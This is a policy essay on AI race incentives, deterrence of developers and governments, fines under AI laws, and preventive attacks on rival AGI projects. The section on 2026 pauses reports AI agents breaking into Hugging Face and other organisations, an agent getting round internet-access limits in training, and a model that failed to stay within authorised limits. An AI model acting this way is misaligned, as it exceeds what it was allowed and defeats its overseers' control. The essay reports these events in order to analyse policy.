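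Money alone is a weaker reason to risk extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines AI that raises incomes by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing human extinction. How long people should use it depends on how much extra income adds to their welfare as they get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount, they should use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If welfare instead levels off, which is another common assumption, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the risk were 2 per cent a year, they should not use the AI at all under either assumption.

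The acceptable risk is higher if AI also lengthens lives, because people tire of longer lives more slowly than of money. Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where he teaches, that if AI also halved death rates, the acceptable risk would rise from 4 per cent to 25 per cent or more.

A developer who valued only his own life would make much the same calculation but count everyone else's death as no loss. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept greater dangers than humanity should. Better safety techniques might not reduce the danger, because such a developer could respond by launching sooner.

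These calculations show what people with certain aims should do. They aren't evidence that any developer has those aims, but they do show that fear of death need not make someone cautious. A threat to a developer's freedom or company could still restrain him, particularly if he would go to prison long before any cure for ageing arrived.

### When danger makes people care less about the future

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives a reason why people who come to believe that the world may end soon might spend less on preventing it, rather than more. Someone who may not be alive next year has less reason to save for it. Their own death matters less to their plans if they care about their descendants, because their children may enjoy what they leave behind. Extinction would kill the children too, so even a devoted parent should discount the future for that risk.

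Suppose a family stays the same size, cares equally about every generation, and discounts the future only because humanity might go extinct. If the chance of extinction is 2 per cent a year, humanity can expect to last about 50 years, and reducing the chance to 1 per cent would add another 50. If the chance is 11 per cent, humanity can expect to last only about nine years, and reducing it to 10 per cent would add less than one. The family would therefore have much more reason to pay for the first reduction.

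This argument is strongest when many dangers continue year after year and people can reduce only one of them, so it applies less well to a single decision to launch an AI system. Avoiding a launch with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone saves a fifth of the future's expected value, and avoiding one with a 40 per cent chance saves two-fifths. But a developer who thought other dangers would soon end the world anyway would see less future to protect in either case.

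Greater impatience would also make centuries of extra life less attractive, so the same fear could weaken both one reason for racing and the reason to invest in safety. Growiec and Prettner's result is theoretical, and they do not measure how patient AI developers are.

### Accepting replacement by AI

Some people do not think the end of human control would be a catastrophe. In a 2023 talk on what he called AI succession, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it, and should be proud of creating something greater than themselves.

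For a developer with this aim, *D* could be zero. In Tan's example, the developer would deploy at a prize of 12.5 even if he knew that every rival had stopped, so an agreement that reassured other developers would not restrain him. If he valued replacement as a gain of 50, he would break even by launching a system with no other use. Warnings about loss of control would not deter him, although he might still care about losing his laboratory.

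Sutton does not run a leading AI company, so his view is not evidence of what the heads of such companies want. One of them, Elon Musk, said when his company xAI launched its Grok 4 model in July 2025 that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. The remark is ambiguous, but it sounds more like curiosity than a wish for AI to replace humanity, and a single remark at a product launch is weak evidence of his aims. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, he had signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for six months.

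### A penalty that only the winner pays

In Tan's model, a penalty on the developer that deploys can deter a developer that expects to be beaten, but a shared catastrophe cannot, because the developer faces the catastrophe either way and the penalty only if it goes first. If the prize is worth 100, going first is worth 70 more than following, so an expected penalty above 70 would stop the developer. A 50% chance of losing 150 would be enough.

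Penalizing developers for racing is ordinary deterrence by retaliation, but the penalty has to come early. A developer that gained control of the world's most powerful technology could ignore a fine, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to collect one. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate.

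He calculates that the deposit would have to be twice each developer's loss from the catastrophe, or 1,000 in the example. This would raise the trigger to 262.5, the prize at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two developers together. But in his equation a developer pays the penalty only if the system turns out to be unsafe, while in his description it loses the deposit for deploying without a certificate, whether or not the system is safe. If the loss were certain, a deposit of 200 would have the same effect. This makes the proposal more practical than he suggests, although no company could afford even a fifth of the deposit he calculates if the catastrophe were global ruin.

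Sharing the prize would also reduce the temptation to race, by narrowing the gap between winning and losing. AI companies might, for example, promise in advance to distribute very large profits, an arrangement some researchers have called a windfall clause. But small shares achieve little in Tan's model. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize raises the trigger from 12.5 to 25, and raising it to 262.5 would require a share of about 48 per cent. A developer that values being first for its own sake would also not care much about a share of the money.

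### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

In a 1986 article, the legal economist Steven Shavell described the judgment-proof problem. Someone who cannot pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to avoid it, because they can lose only what they own.

Suppose an AI company worth $50 billion has a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, so society should be willing to spend up to that much on a precaution that removed the danger. But the company can't lose more than $50 billion, and a 2 per cent chance of losing it is an expected loss of $1 billion. It would refuse to pay $2 billion for the precaution even if it were certain to be held liable. Raising the damages further wouldn't change its decision, because it can't pay more than it has.

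Lawmakers can respond by requiring insurance or a deposit, or by setting and enforcing safety rules. But even an insurer could not pay for a disaster that ruined whole countries. Safety rules avoid this problem because inspectors don't have to wait for a catastrophe to punish a company that skips a safety test. The penalty then only has to exceed what the company saves by skipping the test.

Several governments have chosen this approach. The table compares the largest fines under three laws with a hypothetical company's annual sales of 20 billion euros or dollars.

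| Law | Largest fine | Share of 20 billion in sales |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose AI models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |
| California's frontier AI law of 2025 | $1 million for each violation | 0.005% |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005% to 0.015% |

The European fine grows with the company's sales, so a large company can't dismiss it as easily as the American ones. For the company in the table, it could reach €600 million. But because the maximum depends on past sales, a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would face at most €15 million, however dangerous its research.

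Even a €600 million fine may be too small if speed is worth a great deal. Suppose the company's owners value it at €500 billion and expect a three-month delay to reduce this by 1 per cent. The delay would cost them €5 billion, more than eight times the largest fine, and they may expect regulators to impose less than the maximum. The European Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. This would cost a company with many European customers much more than the fine, but it would matter little to one whose main aim was to be first to superintelligence.

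These laws are more likely to get companies to do the specific things they require. California's law, for example, requires the companies it covers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. Complying costs little, and the authorities can easily see whether a plan exists. A modest fine may be enough, much as a few days in jail persuaded probationers in Hawaii to keep their appointments. That doesn't mean the same fine would make a company give up a lead.

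A company's executives decide whether to race, but its shareholders bear the fines. An executive who expects to become famous or live for centuries might willingly spend the shareholders' money on penalties. Personal liability would threaten him more directly, provided a court could act before he got what he wanted.

### What made companies pause in 2026?

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop developing its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. We would expect a developer to do this if it thought its rivals would carry on regardless.

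Later in the year, however, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training. OpenAI partly stopped training its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

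On 20 September another OpenAI agent got round limits on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said within days that it was pausing all other tool-use training of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

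Tan predicts that a limited disaster will not slow a race unless it changes what the developers stand to gain or lose. OpenAI's pauses could be evidence against him, because its rivals were still releasing models, but the incidents may have changed the payoffs. A break-in damages the reputation of the company whose agents carried it out and may lead to lawsuits and official investigations. A model that ignores its limits is also harder to sell and dangerous to the company itself. Rivals don't share these losses equally, so the losses don't cancel out as those from a shared catastrophe do.

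We can't tell which of these pressures mattered most. A senator opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, and an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the whole industry. But Axios reported that the Commission's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, and OpenAI had paused some work before either inquiry became public. OpenAI said it would resume the training it stopped in September once it was confident it had additional safeguards. This condition is at least consistent with engineers and managers fearing they could not control their own systems.

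The first pauses were short. On 3 September, about six weeks after discovering that its agents were probably responsible for the July attack, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of cyber risk. It restricted the model's hacking abilities instead of withholding the model. Commercial pressure therefore remained, although delaying a product was easier than it would have been if every week's delay meant certain defeat.

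Executives also began asking one another to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Of these, Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should control its pace and promised to match that commitment, and Musk endorsed Amodei's appeal. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

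This kind of appeal could come from a company that wants to slow down, but only if others do, or from one that expects others to refuse and wants credit for asking. Altman's promise to match the evaluators is modest evidence for the first explanation, since one company's offer led another to accept a constraint. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September provides for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that a developer can put caution ahead of speed, because the company gave up a planned release over its own test results, though only after two public failures had made another one more damaging.

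## What should a government do when it cannot tell whether a rival can be deterred?

A government that doesn't understand its rival can make the mistake of relying on deterrence when no threat will work, or of attacking a rival it could have deterred. Before October 2023, Israel relied on threats to restrain Hamas, and they failed. In the early 1960s, American officials who feared Mao's recklessness considered bombing China's nuclear sites, but China was cautious with the bomb once it had one.

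### When is it better to attack?

Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *u* that none of its threats would stop its rival. If the rival acts, the government suffers a harm *H*. A preventive attack brings a loss of *K* whatever happens, and removes the danger with probability *s*. The table shows the government's expected losses when *H* is 1,000, *K* is 100 and *s* is 0.5.

| | Rival is undeterrable | Rival is deterrable |
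|---|---|---|
| Rely on threats | 1,000 | 0 |
| Attack | 100 + 500 = 600 | 100 |

Relying on threats has an expected loss of *uH*. Attacking has an expected loss of *K* + *u*(1 − *s*)*H*, because an undeterrable rival that survives the attack will still act. The attack is therefore better only when

*u* · *s* · *H* > *K*

Given the figures in the table, *u* must exceed 20 per cent. If the attack were certain to work, *u* would only have to exceed 10 per cent. A government that attacked ten rivals at that lower threshold would, on average, attack nine that threats would have deterred.

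The greater the feared harm, the lower the probability needed to justify an attack. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, the American vice-president Dick Cheney said in November 2001 that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaida build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain. If a government compares expected harms, a 1 per cent chance justifies an attack, even one certain to succeed, only if the feared harm is more than 100 times the harm from attacking. That might be true of a raid on one laboratory, but it is much less likely to be true of a war.

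The same reasoning makes the rule dangerous when officials fear total domination or extinction. They can then justify an attack even when *u* is very small, and nobody can reliably tell a 1 per cent chance from a 0.1 per cent chance.

### What the rule leaves out

*K* has to include the expected loss from the rival's retaliation. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival will retaliate and inflict a loss of 1,000, *K* doubles to 200 and the threshold rises from 20 to 40 per cent. If the chance is 50 per cent, *K* is 600, which is more than the 500 that the attack could save, so the government should not attack even if it is sure that its rival is undeterrable. The same would be true of many attacks on nuclear-armed rivals.

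An attack can also make a deterrable rival more hostile, as Israel's attack on Osirak may have done. If a deterrable rival that survives an attack has a 20 per cent chance of becoming undeterrable, the threshold rises from 20 to 33 per cent, even if the rival does not retaliate.

The rule also assumes that the government must decide now. If *u* is 25 per cent, attacking now reduces the expected loss from 250 to 225. But suppose the government could learn its rival's type for certain by waiting a year. It would then attack only if the rival could not be deterred, and its expected loss would be 150. Waiting would be better unless the attack's chance of success fell below 20 per cent in the meantime. The advantage of waiting is smaller in practice, because real intelligence is never this good and the rival might act first.

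The simple threshold is too high in one respect, because it ignores the chance that a deterrable rival may still act through an accident or a misjudgement like that of Argentina's junta in 1982. If that chance were 5 per cent, and a successful attack would remove it too, the threshold would fall from 20 to about 16 per cent. The other corrections will usually matter more against a rival that can retaliate.

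### The effect of having many rivals

Deterring one rival is easier than deterring twenty. Suppose each rival has a 5 per cent chance of being undeterrable. The table shows the probability that all of them are deterrable.

| Number of rivals | Independent chances | Partly linked | Completely linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 91% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 74% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 60% | 95% |

The chances would be linked if the same event could make many rivals undeterrable at once. In the third column, there is a one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough that convinces many governments that the first to build superintelligence will control the world. Each rival has a 32 per cent chance of being undeterrable if the breakthrough happens and a 2 per cent chance if it does not, so the average is still 5 per cent.

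When rivals' chances of being undeterrable are linked, deterrence is more likely to work on all of them, but if it fails, it is likely to fail with several at once. A government can also learn about one rival from another. In the partly linked case, if one rival proves undeterrable, the government should raise its estimate of the chance that each of the others is undeterrable from 5 to 21 per cent.

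A preventive attack is a poor answer to this problem. Suppose twenty rivals each have an independent 5% chance of causing the same disaster, which would do 1,000 units of harm in total. The expected loss is about 640. A perfectly successful attack on one rival would reduce that loss by only 19, because the others might still cause the disaster. A measure that made every rival's attempt half as likely to succeed would reduce it by about 244.

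*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries. Most of them probably had no realistic chance of building it. But even cautious developers may disagree about whether a system is safe, and the least cautious one can launch it without the others' consent, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Threats may not deter a developer who sincerely believes his system is safe, because he doesn't expect to cause the disaster that would bring punishment.

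### Pretending to be mad

A leader who talks recklessly may be undeterrable, or may want others to think so. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is undeterrable at 10 per cent. If nine in ten undeterrable leaders and six in ten deterrable ones talk recklessly, hearing such talk should raise the estimate only to 14 per cent. If only one in ten deterrable leaders talked that way, the estimate should rise to 50 per cent.

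Richard Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recalled that Nixon called his approach to North Vietnam the "Madman Theory". Nixon wanted the country's leaders to believe that he might do anything to end the war, including using nuclear weapons. The Bulwark's *‘Madman Theory’ Confronts a Real Madman* traces the idea to Dwight Eisenhower's nuclear threats during the Korean War, which ended while Nixon was vice-president. But the article argues that Stalin's death probably did more to end that war than the threats did.

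In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert and sent nuclear-armed bombers on patrol over the Arctic. He hoped to alarm the Soviet Union into putting pressure on North Vietnam, but North Vietnam made no significant concessions.

The political scientist Roseanne McManus tested whether such a reputation helps. In *Crazy Like a Fox*, she measured how often news reports described leaders as mad and compared this with the military disputes those leaders faced. Her corrected results (McManus 2020) offer little support for the Madman Theory. Other countries were more likely to start disputes with leaders who had a strong reputation for madness. When these leaders started disputes, their opponents were more likely to respond with military action than to give way.

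A slight reputation for madness seemed to help leaders in disputes, but only those whose country had less than about 40 per cent of the two sides' combined military strength. McManus suggests that an opponent may believe a mad leader's threats but not his promises. The opponent then has less reason to give in, because the leader might attack anyway. This is less of a problem for a weak country's leader, since the opponent has less to fear from him later.

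The kind of madness may also matter. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, distinguishes leaders who seem to calculate sensibly but pursue extreme aims from those who don't seem to calculate at all. She also separates madness that appears only in certain situations from madness that is part of a leader's character. She argues that extreme aims limited to certain situations help a leader most in bargaining. For example, an opponent can then believe that the leader will fight for one island without expecting him to fight over everything else.

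Leaders who can be deterred have a reason to feign recklessness as long as they think it will work, as Nixon did. If they knew how rarely it works, few would try it, and reckless talk would be better evidence that a leader cannot be deterred.

### Better evidence than words

A rival's past conduct is harder to fake than a reputation for madness. In McManus's data, leaders who had recently started more disputes were more likely to start new ones. A strong reputation for madness in news reports did not significantly predict new disputes, although a continuous measure of the same reputation did. Leaders with a strong reputation were also less likely than others to respond with military action when another country challenged them. This result was weaker in some of her checks, but it suggests that news reports are a poor guide to how a leader will respond to danger.

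A leader who has repeatedly started disputes is willing to take risks, but threats may still stop him. The most useful evidence is what he did when a credible threat endangered something he valued. China's decision to negotiate with the Soviet Union in 1969 is better evidence about Mao than his speeches are. Even this evidence can mislead, because a rival's situation can change, or the rival may behave well while preparing an attack.

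A government can also test its rival by offering a deal that some types of rival would accept and others would refuse. Suppose it offers trade worth 50 to the rival in return for opening data centres to inspectors. Inspections would do 20 worth of harm to a rival with nothing to hide, through lost secrets and inconvenience, but 200 to a rival with a secret weapons project, so only the first would accept. Refusal is weaker evidence than acceptance, since an innocent rival may fear that inspectors will help its enemies choose targets.

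The offer shows what the rival is doing but doesn't settle whether it can be deterred. A rival with a secret project might still abandon it under a serious threat. But a government that knows there is no such project doesn't need to answer that question yet.

Domestic politics provides a third kind of evidence. McManus, in *Statements of Resolve*, found that when foreign governments judge whether an American president will carry out a threat, they consider his popularity and how hawkish the people who could block him are. A government can ask similar questions about a rival it wants to deter. If a leader with apocalyptic aims needs the consent of generals who want to live, threatening the generals may be enough to deter him. These domestic constraints are easier to observe in a democracy than in a dictatorship. They can also push a cautious leader towards war.

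### Would governments attack over AI?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examine whether the prospect of AGI could lead to preventive war. They consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. They think a country that already had AGI would be more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a country without AGI would be to attack to stop a rival from gaining one. They reach the same conclusions in a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

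Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises their framework in his newsletter (Clark, *Import AI 430*, 2025). The framework's four variables roughly match the terms in the attack rule.

| Variable in the framework | Closest term in the rule |
|---|---|
| How the balance of power is expected to shift | *H* |
| How well a preventive attack would work | *s* |
| What the attack would cost | *K* |
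| Whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable | *u* |

The last match is the least exact, because a leader may expect a stronger rival to make excessive demands without fighting. War is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets it first.

The rule suggests one reason a monopolist might be more willing to attack. It would already have seen what AGI could do, and so be less likely to dismiss the danger. If AGI had also improved its weapons and defences, an attack would be more likely to succeed and retaliation would hurt less. A country without AGI would have neither advantage, and would be attacking because of a technology that might never arrive.

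Clark notes that people who warn governments about AI may make war more likely if they convince leaders that AGI will transform the balance of power. But leaders who don't understand the technology could also misjudge a rival's project or ignore the danger of losing control of their own. It seems better to tell leaders about both the danger and the uncertainty.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that uncertainty about what AGI will do could strengthen the pressure to attack, but could also discourage leaders from taking a great risk when they can't tell how large or close the danger is.

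Rendall and colleagues share several of the MAIM critics' doubts about attacking a nuclear-armed rival's data centres, and add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and leaders might risk one again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is another possible cause of war.

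How much a government should fear a rival's AGI depends partly on whether its own nuclear deterrent would still work. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that it probably would, because he expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from an opponent with superintelligence. If he is right, a government that lets its rival build AGI can still deter the rival from using it in an attack. Others think that a superintelligence might find every nuclear-armed submarine, and nobody can test either claim yet.

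Some American analysts want their government to prepare for an attack anyway. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that officials rehearse a decision to block a Chinese AGI project, including what would justify it and which methods they would use. CNAS also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, and that Chinese developers care less about building it than Silicon Valley developers do. Both points weaken the case for an attack, since they imply a lower *H* and less urgency.

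Even planning carries a risk. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the same report as suggesting military strikes on Chinese data centres. A Chinese official who read this might think an American attack more likely, and China could then apply the attack rule to the United States.

### What the alternatives need from a rival

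A government that can't tell whether its rival is deterrable should ask how much each of its options depends on the answer.

| Measure | What it needs from the rival | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation | Something to lose, and belief in the threat | Fails against unusual aims or heavy discounting |
| Restricting chips and model weights | Nothing, if suppliers cooperate | Better algorithms need fewer chips |
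| Defence and resilience | Nothing | May not be enough against superintelligence |
| Verification | Consent to inspections | Gives warning but doesn't stop a violation |
| Assurances | Fear that a believable promise could ease | The promise may be hard to believe |
| Shared benefits | Preferring a safe share to a gamble on winning everything | Doesn't satisfy a rival that wants to be first |
| Shared safety research | A wish to control its own AI | May lead the rival to launch sooner |

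Restricting access to chips works whatever rivals' aims are and however many rivals there are, but it mostly just delays them. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence with widely available hardware. They also note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls, for instance by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Restrictions also remove a possible threat, because a country that already can't buy chips can't be threatened with losing access to them. And a rival motivated mainly by fear may see the restrictions as a first step towards an attack.

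Verification needs the rival's consent, but the government doesn't have to trust the rival afterwards. It can also show whether the rival keeps its promises when breaking them would be tempting. If inspectors find a violation, the government still has to respond with threats, restrictions or force. An undeterrable rival might accept inspections to gain time and expel the inspectors later, so the agreed limits should leave it far from a finished system.

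Assurances and shared benefits work best on a rival that races because it fears defeat. But if a country gained overwhelming power, nobody could make it keep an earlier promise to share the benefits or leave others alone. It could make the promise more believable by sharing some benefits early, or by giving its rivals some control over the project before the project gave it a decisive advantage.

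Safety research is easier to share because even a government that wants to win gains nothing if its rival loses control of an AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to AI safety problems in the same way, which would also signal a wish to avoid a race. Only one country would have to find a solution for everyone to benefit. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to argue that shared catastrophic risks could also lead the United States and China to cooperate on keeping AGI from spreading. Neither sharing research nor this kind of cooperation would restrain a developer who welcomed humanity's replacement by AI. A government would also have to withhold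 research that mainly made its rival's systems more powerful.

Resilience needs the least cooperation. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prepare to avoid disaster however AI develops, including by finding ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Burdette and Demelash, like Mazarr, recommend dispersed and hardened data centres. In the attack rule, such data centres reduce a rival's *s*, while better defences reduce a government's own *H*. If they cut that harm from 1,000 to 400, the threshold for an attack with an even chance of success would rise from 20 to 50 per cent. The government could then tolerate being wrong about its rival more often, and would have less reason to start a war over a suspicion.
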